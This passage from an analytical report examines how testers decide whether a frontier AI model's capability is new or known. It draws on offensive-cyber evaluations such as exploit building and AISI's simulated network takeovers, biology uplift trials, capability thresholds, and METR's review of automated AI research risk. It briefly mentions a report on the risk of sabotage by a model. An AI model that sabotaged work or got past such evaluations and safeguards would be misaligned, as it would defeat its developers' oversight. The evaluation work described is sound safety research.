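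Mythos Preview was clearly much better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits. It is less certain that it could build a kind of exploit that no earlier model could, though this seems more likely than not for the protected browser component. To find out, testers could give Opus 4.6 the best available scaffold and 100 attempts at each of the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited. If all 2,100 attempts failed, Opus 4.6's average success rate would probably be below 0.15%, and the capability would be new relative to that model, whereas a few successes would make the capability a known one.

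### Why the first comparisons found a tie

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, gave a much lower estimate for Mythos Preview than Epoch AI did. It pooled the public hacking results available at the time and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Even its 90th-percentile estimate for Mythos Preview, 2.6 months, was below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

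Much of the disagreement comes from testing different checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. Some outside testers had received an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, while Project Glasswing's partners got a stronger one in April. Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. The first analysis was therefore roughly right about the early checkpoint, which supplied much of its data. But its margin of error covered only uncertainty in the trend and the scores, not the difference between checkpoints.

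The tests were also too easy. On CyberGym, in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated this small gap as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, partly because some of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. If, for illustration, only 85% of the tasks could be solved as written, GPT-5.5 would have failed 3.8% of the solvable tasks and Mythos Preview 2.2%, which is about 40% fewer failures even though their scores differ by only 1.3 points.

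ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which can measure the difference between these models, appeared only after the announcement. The first analysis also left out Anthropic's examples of newly discovered flaws because it had no comparable figures for other models. That rule was reasonable, but it removed most of the evidence about the ability Anthropic was claiming.

Even a true tie with GPT-5.5 would not have made this a known capability, because OpenAI had not released GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made its announcement. A tie would have meant that two developers had reached the same level at nearly the same time.

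### Completing a long attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulation called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a complete cyberattack. The model starts with access to a company's network and must take over the network, a 32-step process that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms.

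In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and finished an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16, and its best run reached step 28. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

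Opus 4.6 may have been able to complete the whole attack sometimes, even though it failed in all ten attempts. By the formula for long tasks given earlier, if it had the same chance of success at every step, an average of 16 steps out of 32 would imply a chance of about 95.3% per step. It would then complete the attack about 22% of the time (0.953³²), and all ten attempts would fail about 9% of the time. Ten failures are therefore somewhat surprising for a model that could sometimes finish, but they don't rule out that ability.

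The number of attempts matters a great deal here, because a model that finishes 22% of the time would fail all five runs of a five-run test about three times out of ten. AISI's chart gives ten full-length runs each for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but only five for several older models, including Opus 4.5. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses earlier data from the same simulation, also describes five runs per model.

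The formula doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could complete the attack, because very different assumptions would give the same average. Suppose Opus 4.6 had a 95.8% chance of completing each of the first 28 steps and no chance of completing step 29. It would still average 16 steps, but it would never finish. Its best run stopped at step 28, which fits this explanation about as well as it fits bad luck.

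The steps may not be equally hard. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a model could have stalled there because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulation also groups its 32 steps into nine milestones, and steps within a milestone may well succeed or fail together.

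Comparing the completions directly gives a similar result. If Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview checkpoint were equally capable, all three completions would come from the checkpoint about 11% of the time. The same calculation for the newer checkpoint's six completions gives about 0.5%, so the newer checkpoint was almost certainly more likely to finish than Opus 4.6. The difference between the two checkpoints on this simulation (3 completions versus 6) could easily be luck.

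A second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves an industrial control system. The early checkpoint never completed it, and AISI found that it got stuck on the ordinary office-computer sections. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. This makes it more likely that the model really improved between checkpoints. AISI concludes that its estimates can change as much with later versions of the same model as with a new release.

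We can be highly confident that Mythos Preview was more reliable than Opus 4.6 at long attacks, but it is still unclear whether this reflects a new capability. Opus 4.6 came close enough to finishing these attacks that a known but rare capability is at least as plausible as a new one.

This would be one of the cheapest parts of the dispute to settle. AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 60 more runs would cost about $5,100. If all 60 failed, the completion rate would probably be below 5%, well below the 22% that the formula predicts. Testers could also start Opus 4.6 at step 29, with the first 28 steps already done. If it can complete the last four steps, it is capable of every individual step. They should also try a larger computing budget, since AISI found that performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per run.

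### What later tests have shown

GPT-5.5 soon matched the early checkpoint on The Last Ones, so what Mythos Preview could do there in April was not unique to it for long. *How good is Mythos?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI's later report lists 3 completions.

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, based on an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025, it estimated that these were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the faster trend. AISI could not say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. It also couldn't measure the jump precisely, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours.

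By July, AISI was calling the two models' gains in hacking capability among the largest it had seen since it began testing. This supports Anthropic's claim of a large improvement, but the tests behind AISI's assessment mostly measure how often models succeed at kinds of tasks it was already using.

Anthropic's next model in the series, Mythos 5, was only modestly better. Epoch AI reports that it completed 36.7% of its runs on a set of long attack scenarios built by Irregular, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but scored well below it, so being the newest model tested does not by itself explain Mythos Preview's April result.

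Open-weight models have been catching up with the models that came before Mythos Preview. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 on the long simulations, which put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would reach its level between August and November 2026, but AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jump in capability.

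## Where the distinction blurs in general-purpose models

A tester who reports a new capability has to name it, and whether it counts as new can depend on the name. Narrow systems rarely have this problem. Jo and Wilson use the example of an algorithm that detects one rare disease. Its developer can list everything it does, so if the next version detects a second disease, that capability is clearly new.

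General-purpose models have no such list. The EU's AI Act defines them partly by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers can't try everything such a model might do. They test a sample of tasks and generalise, so they need some idea of which tasks belong together. Even a single exam question can draw on memory, language and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a higher score doesn't show which of these improved.

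### The problem of grain

Suppose a new model, working alone, delivers working software for a project that would take a skilled person a week. Earlier models wrote good code for tasks of an hour or two but never finished a project like this. Whether the capability is new depends on whether testers define it as "programming", which earlier models could already do, or as "running a week-long project alone", which they could not.

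A broad name and a narrow name for the same capability can both be accurate, but whether the capability counts as new depends on which name is used. If capabilities are named as broadly as "producing text", no language model has had a new one for years. If they are named as narrowly as possible, every exercise that a model solves for the first time is a new capability. A developer has a reason to use the broad name if it wants to avoid extra testing, and the narrow name in its marketing.

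Testers need a way to decide how broadly or narrowly to define a capability, and it shouldn't depend on the answer they would like. They could look for patterns in test scores, compare what different tasks require, or ask what users can do with the result.

### Patterns in test scores

If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Factor analysis uses these correlations to look for a few hidden factors that could explain many scores. If programming and long projects belonged to different factors, testers would have a reason to count them as separate capabilities.

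Recent analyses mostly find one large factor. The analyses include Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). The shares in the table aren't strictly comparable, because Zhu and Kearns count only the variation that the tests have in common.

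| Source | Data | Variation explained by the largest factor | Number of factors supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset of model responses called WILD | Almost 70% | Up to 3 |
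| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks from one benchmark | 72% | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 1 |

Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, which would also produce a large factor, so the factor may not be an ability. When Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, the largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data are also consistent with no fall.

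Kearns argues that the factor mostly reflects model size. When the statistical model included size, three main factors with shares of 41%, 36% and 14% replaced that factor. But Kearns had also converted the scores to a different scale, and the converted scores produced almost the same three factors when the statistical model left size out. The conversion therefore seems to explain most of the change. A similar conversion had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the largest factor's share to about 92%.

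Krakauer reports that the largest factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once developers began training models to reason at length. The later figure comes from only four models and four benchmarks. With so few models, even four unrelated benchmarks would give about 60% on average. A real fall would suggest that models are becoming more specialised, but Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm one.

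Zhu's study is the most relevant to the week-long project because 4 of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with several steps and tools. Zhu examined their construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Zhu looked for a separate factor behind the four work benchmarks and, under rules fixed in advance, found none. Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the work benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%.

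The second result suggests that one number leaves out some information, but not that paid work is a separate ability. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, and their advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

The week-long project looks like more of the same general capability by this evidence, but factor analysis is badly suited to detecting an ability that only the newest model has. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, points out that an ability explains no differences between models if nearly all of them have it or nearly all lack it. Suppose 1 model in 96 can finish the project, and its general score is 2.5 standard deviations above average. The correlation between general scores and success on the project is about 0.26, so the general factor explains about 7% of the variation in project results. The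 other 93% would count as noise or a quirk of that one test. A separate factor could appear only once enough models could finish such projects, and the capability would no longer be new by then.

### What a task demands

Testers can instead describe tasks by the abilities they require. In a 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced ADeLe, which rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. A rating of 0 means the task makes no demand of that kind, and the top rating is "5 or above". The language model GPT-4o rates the tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

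The method places models on the same scales. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on tasks where no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if testers added many more copies of the hardest questions, the percentage correct would fall below 40% but the ability score would still be 4.3.

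The table shows how this might work for the week-long project. The ratings are invented, and the other 14 scales matter little for either task.

| Scale | One-hour exercise | Week-long project | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of formal sciences, including computing | 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Critical thinking, including monitoring one's own work | 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
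| Volume (time a person would need) | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The earlier model meets every demand of the exercise but falls short of the project's demands on two scales. It knows enough about computing and reasons well enough for the project, but it cannot keep track of its own work or keep going for long enough.

If the project's rating for critical thinking were 2 instead of 4, the two tasks would differ only in volume. Zhou and colleagues compare this to putting ten simple additions into one exercise and requiring all ten answers to be correct. The exercise becomes harder, but it doesn't require more skill with numbers. In that case, testers would have good reason to treat the project as a larger task that uses a known capability.

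Under ADeLe, though, the project can never count as a new capability, whatever its ratings. Every ability is already on the list and every model has some amount of it, so a new model can only have more. Testers choose scales instead of a name, which is an improvement because they can choose the scales before they see the results. They would still need to decide how large a rise on a scale makes the old evidence unusable.

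The first version of the scales covers only text, so it can't measure a model's ability to diagnose a boiler from a recording. Few of its questions require a model to act over many steps. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, none newer than early 2025.

### What a user can now achieve

A third approach is to separate capabilities wherever the difference changes what somebody can do. For example, a shop owner who can't program might have got useful pieces of code from the earlier model but had to hire someone to put them together, whereas the new model produces a working stock-control system. For this user, the model's ability to finish the project alone is a different capability from writing code.

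For a software company, the same result may change very little, because its programmers could already assemble the pieces. Testers using this approach therefore have to specify both the user and the task. In safety testing, the user might be a criminal with no technical training, and the task might be taking control of a company's network.

Consequences are closest to what testers care about, but they can change even when the model's abilities don't. If a developer cuts the price of a model by 90%, some users can afford projects they couldn't before. This would count as a new capability under a purely consequence-based rule, but under this report's definition, lower cost is an improvement to a known one. Testers would do better to use consequences to decide which tasks to list separately, then check whether earlier models could do each task and record the cost.

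For the week-long project, testers would write "completes a week of programming work without a programmer's help" on the list before testing begins. If earlier models fail at this after comparable effort by the testers, the capability is new at that level of detail. The demand ratings can then help explain what changed.

### New combinations of old skills

Deciding whether a capability is new is harder when it is a new combination of known skills. A week-long project, for example, combines planning, coding, testing and repair, and an earlier model may be able to do each of these separately.

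Yu, Kaur and colleagues designed *Skill-Mix* (2023) to test directly how well models combine skills. They drew up lists of about 100 language skills, such as metaphor and self-serving bias, and about 100 topics. They chose several skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write a few sentences about the topic that used every skill. Language models graded the results. Most of the models tested struggled with more than two or three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five.

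One hundred skills form about 75 million sets of five, or 7.5 billion combinations when each set is paired with each of 100 topics. Yu and colleagues argue that most of these combinations could not have appeared in GPT-4's training data, so the model must have combined skills itself.

This argument is weaker if the skills are common. Suppose a training set contains 10 billion short passages, the topic appears in 1 passage in 1,000, and the skills occur independently. If each skill appears in 1% of passages, the chance that even one passage combines all five skills on that topic is about 1 in 1,000. If each appears in 5%, about three such passages would be expected. Real skills tend to occur together, so some combinations are more common than this calculation suggests. The grading is another weakness, because GPT-4 was one of the graders. Carro and colleagues advise against having a model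 grade its own answers, since it may score them too highly.

In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on good examples that combined two or three skills. The models became better at combining four or five skills, and at combining skills that had not appeared in the examples. Models seem able to learn a general ability to combine skills, rather than having to learn each combination separately.

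This result supports the view that a new combination of skills is usually not a new capability. Once a model is good at combining skills, its success with one more set is unsurprising. Counting each set separately would also give a single model billions of new capabilities, too many for testers to use.

Many of the tasks that worry testers combine several skills. Someone planning a cyberattack gains little from a model that can find a weakness, write an exploit and move through a network but can't carry out these steps in sequence. If experts cleared earlier models because none could complete the sequence, that reason doesn't apply to a model that can.

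Testers can distinguish the two cases by measuring each skill separately. Jo and Wilson describe a family of statistical models from educational testing in which some questions require all of several skills, while others require any one of them. If a task requires all five of its skills, then by the earlier formula for long tasks, raising the success rate at each skill from 60% to 90% should raise the completion rate from about 8% to 59%. Better individual skills would fully explain such a gain.

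Suppose instead that both models succeed at each skill 90% of the time, but the earlier one never completes the combined task and the new one completes it 59% of the time. The earlier model must lack something that none of the five separate tests requires, such as carrying a result from one step to the next. A combination seems worth calling a new capability only in this second case, and only if the earlier model still fails after a proper retest.

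### Model, product or deployment

A model can also gain an apparent ability from its tools. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined a model with a web browser, a command line and tools for in-depth research. OpenAI classified the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, its first to be classified that way, and switched on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In April, OpenAI had judged o3, then its most capable reasoning model, to be below the High level.

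ChatGPT agent used a newly trained model as well as new tools, so the tools alone may not explain its High classification. Running o3 with the agent's tools, and the agent's model without them, would separate the two effects. In August, OpenAI gave the same classification to the reasoning model in GPT-5.

The case raises the question of whether testers should assess a model, a product or a deployment. The model is the trained network. The product adds tools, instructions and filters. A deployment is a product in a particular setting, with particular users and permissions. For example, an energy company might let an assistant read customers' bills, while a bank might let the same assistant move money.

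Carro and colleagues define the evaluated subject as the subject of the capability claim, so the right unit to evaluate depends on what the developer wants to claim. A claim that thieves could do little harm with a stolen model has to be about the model itself, because thieves can remove the filters and attach their own tools. A claim that ordinary customers can't get dangerous instructions is about the product. A claim that the assistant can't empty someone's bank account depends on the deployment.

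Testing every deployment in full is impractical. If a developer sells each of three products to 50 companies, it has 150 deployments, and testing each one for 20 business days would take 3,000 business days. To test capabilities, the most useful unit is probably the model with the best tools a realistic user could attach. This gives an upper estimate of capability that applies to many products, and the developer can then test each product's filters and permissions separately.

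### Should testers drop the distinction?

Given these difficulties, testers could simplify their reports by no longer sorting capabilities into new and known. They would report only how often a model succeeds at each dangerous task, at what cost and with how much help.

The distinction between new and known capabilities blurs because success rates are continuous and retests can't show that a rate is zero. The distinction is also a poor guide to danger, since a model that goes from 2% to 90% on a task has probably become more dangerous than one that goes from zero to 3%. Familiar names for abilities can mislead as well. Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on some tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on others, because the tests demand different amounts of it. It is therefore more useful to ask how much reasoning a model can do than whether it can reason.

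The best reason to keep the distinction is that old safety evidence applies only to tasks of the same kind. Suppose a filter blocked 99% of dangerous chemistry questions typed as text. That figure is useful for a new model that answers the same questions more accurately, since the filter is still screening the same questions. But testers can infer almost nothing from it about a model that takes instructions from photographs of laboratory equipment, even if they have measured precisely how well that model answers written questions.

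Results from the demand scales support this. Zhou and colleagues used them to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by how often a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. The decline was larger for models trained to reason at length, which are the kind testers now deal with most. (Microsoft's article says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure closely matches the preprint's score for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions.)

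These scores fall gradually, so the relevance of old evidence is also a matter of degree, but a tester still has to decide whether to rerun a test. One reasonable place to draw the line is where the old evidence stops predicting the new results.

For the week-long project, the tester could start from short tasks. Suppose the project has 40 one-hour tasks, and any mistake ruins it. An earlier model that gets each task right 90% of the time would finish about 1.5% of projects, and a new model that gets each right 97% of the time would finish about 30%. If the new model finishes 6 of 20 projects, its reliability on short tasks explains the result, and those tasks remain a reasonable guide.

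If the new model finishes 16 out of 20 projects, something else has changed. It may be finding and repairing its own mistakes before they ruin the project. The testers could check by giving both models half-finished projects with a mistake planted in each. If the earlier model can't repair them even with extra attempts and better tools, the new capability is repairing mistakes, which is much narrower than "running a week-long project alone". Any earlier safety argument that relied on a model's mistakes piling up over a long task would then need new evidence.

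## Decide what the finding means for release

A developer's decision to release a model depends on how dangerous a capability is as well as whether it is new. Danger here means what somebody could do with the model that they couldn't do, or couldn't afford to do, without it. The table gives a real example of each combination of novelty and danger.

| | Little added danger | Serious added danger |
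|---|---|---|
| Known capability | Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on a long virology task, and Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 | Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits for Firefox flaws, and Opus 4.6 had built 2 |
| New capability | In October 2024, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the first Claude model that could operate a computer through its screen | Mythos Preview ran code of its choice in a protected browser component, and Opus 4.6 never did |

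Crossing a threshold can mean little, as the virology scores show. Anthropic had decided to consider a score above 0.80 notable. Opus 4.6 narrowly missed that threshold, and Mythos Preview passed it by scoring 0.02 higher. Anthropic still judged the two models effectively similar for assessing the risk from known weapons.

Computer use was new for Anthropic's models, but the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed about six in seven tasks on a standard computer-use test, and Anthropic decided that the model needed no stricter safeguards than before. Computer use becomes more dangerous once a model can do it reliably and unattended, even though the capability is no longer new by then.

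The browser result probably shows a new capability, but whether it does hardly matters for the release decision. An attacker could succeed often with Mythos Preview, even if Opus 4.6 would have succeeded once in a thousand attempts.

### What thresholds mean by "new"

Two leading developers distinguish between old and new in their capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a High level for capabilities that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical level for those that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm".

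In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so this wording may change.

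Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2 respectively. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, a model crosses CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.

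Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold on 26 May. Under the April version, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to develop weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that many models already met a very literal reading of this definition, because they made such teams more productive in general. A model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Such a model would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

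The revised threshold requires the model to do more, but the weapon can be less destructive, since damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. The same model could therefore get different verdicts in April and June, which is a good reason to record the threshold version with the result.

Anthropic's expert exercise for Mythos Preview shows how a developer can turn such wording into numerical thresholds. More than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Anthropic would take a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, it wanted at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, to give a 4. The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

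In these thresholds, "new" describes the weapon or the route to harm, not the model's capability. A model could cross CB-2 by becoming reliable at ten steps that earlier models managed only occasionally. A new capability, such as troubleshooting laboratory work from photographs, wouldn't on its own cross CB-2 if it helped only with known weapons. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a new capability puts a model at Critical or CB-2, or that a known one keeps it below them.

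### Test what stands in an attacker's way

If developers can't clear a model for release by comparing it with its predecessors, they have two more demanding options. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify something that currently prevents an attack, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model removes it. If it doesn't, the model may add little risk even if it is excellent at everything else. In a threat simulation assessment, people or models safely imitate a large part of the attack, so testers don't have to correctly guess the bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum describes these as a rough sequence, though developers often run them in parallel.

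One of Anthropic's trials for Mythos Preview works mainly as a bottleneck assessment. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote without a human partner averaged 4.0, so working with people didn't obviously make its results worse.

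Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Suppose each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the rest. At an average of 4.3, about one protocol in 140 would contain none of them:

(1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.7%

At an average of 1.8, the figure would be 15%. As with the long tasks above, most of the gain in usable protocols comes late. The averages are also uncertain because the groups were small. In a previous trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which was better than with Opus 4.6, perhaps because they had four days to do the work instead of three.

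Experts can choose the wrong bottleneck. Even if they choose the right one, an attacker may get past it by combining two models with different strengths, and better tools can remove it after release without any change to the model. The Forum therefore suggests that developers leave a margin for such improvements or treat their results as valid only for a limited time.

### What a laboratory trial can exclude

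Threat simulations avoid some of these problems, but they need many participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. Of the participants who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who could use only the internet.

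Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. The uncertainty follows from the counts:

- Difference: 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 points.
- Standard error: √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points.
- 95% interval: −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points.

The trial does rule out a very large effect. If AI help had enabled a fifth of novices to finish, the chance of a result as low as 4 out of 77 would have been less than 1 in 4,000. In mid-2025, chatbots could not turn most novices into competent virologists, at least in this laboratory and on these tasks.

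The result can't rule out that AI help doubled the completion rate, because the upper end of the interval would raise the rate from 6.6% without AI to about 13% with it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 320 people in each group, more than four times the actual group size. Single tasks provide more information because more people completed them. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Chance could still explain that gap, but it favors the AI group, unlike the main result.

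The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, or about later models. The Forum notes that the organisers of such studies remove some real obstacles by providing a laboratory, materials and a clear goal. That tends to overstate how many people would succeed outside the study. Because these studies are so expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to measure the general level of risk, not for every release. A developer that relies on an old trial then has to compare its new model with the ones in the trial and show that it is no more helpful.

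### When a model passes every rule-out test

Developers have often relied on rule-out tests. Failing one shows that a model lacks something a dangerous capability would need. For example, a model that can't complete a research task of a few hours can't replace a research team. Passing proves much less, because a model that programs very well may still be unable to choose a worthwhile project. Once models pass all the tests, the results are almost no help in judging whether a model has reached the threshold.

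Anthropic no longer used its automated research tasks to decide whether Mythos Preview could dramatically speed up AI research, because the models immediately before it had already exceeded the top human performance thresholds. Mythos Preview passed every 4-hour and 8-hour mark and two of the three 40-hour marks. It missed the third on a task in which the model writes a compiler, where it passed 77% of the hardest checks and the mark was 90%. Anthropic still published the scores so that readers could compare models.

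Three other kinds of evidence largely took their place, alongside the capability trend. Of 18 staff Anthropic asked about the model, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with staff, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions. Questioning only the people who gave high answers would have been very unlikely to raise the numbers.

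Anthropic also published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial, and a user found four factual errors in it even after asking for checks. In another, a user asked whether Anthropic's own service accepted two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident, contradictory explanations before the user asked it to test this, which took one request. Anthropic considers these faults typical and doubts that better prompting would remove them. But readers can't tell how often they occur, or how many errors a human researcher would make on the same tasks.

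The decisive evidence was the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. After talking to employees and watching their work, the officer concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic calls this an informed judgement whose basis is inherently hard to show to others.

One outside test produced evidence that is easier to check than an officer's impressions, because other testers could repeat an experiment like it with later models. A tester gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights. The model found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6, though it lacked judgement about its own ideas and ran short of time. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those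 four.

A later review by METR shows how much such a judgement depends on access. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, then reviewed the company's August account of the risk from automated research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

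METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold is a doubling, with AI plausibly a substantial cause. The estimate is just below a doubling, but the interval extends well above it. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

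These figures include models that Anthropic had not released. The scores of the released models alone fit a single step up at Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single step no longer explains the scores once the internal models are included. That seems right if METR's estimate holds, in which case the public scores gave a misleading picture of the trend.

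Anthropic then changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told American regulators it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, puts that model below the threshold but calls the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic "observes or expects", and the company's future pace doesn't depend on one model. The more important finding, that Anthropic had met the threshold, is missing from the system card.

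Most readers still can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, including findings that mattered to its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on whoever Anthropic allows to see the redacted findings.

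A developer can also stop trying to rule a capability out. It then has to show that its safeguards would work if the model did have the capability, which may be easier to test. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming more difficult and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached its earlier research threshold. It still judged Opus 4.6 to be below that threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

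### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI faced a similar decision about hacking. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. The pause follows from the framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began a limited release two days later. The version for general customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

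"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "has reached". Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model is Critical. They then run a test that a Critical model would pass 90% of the time and a lesser model 20% of the time:

- If the model passes, the chance that it is Critical rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%.
- If it fails, the chance falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or 5%.

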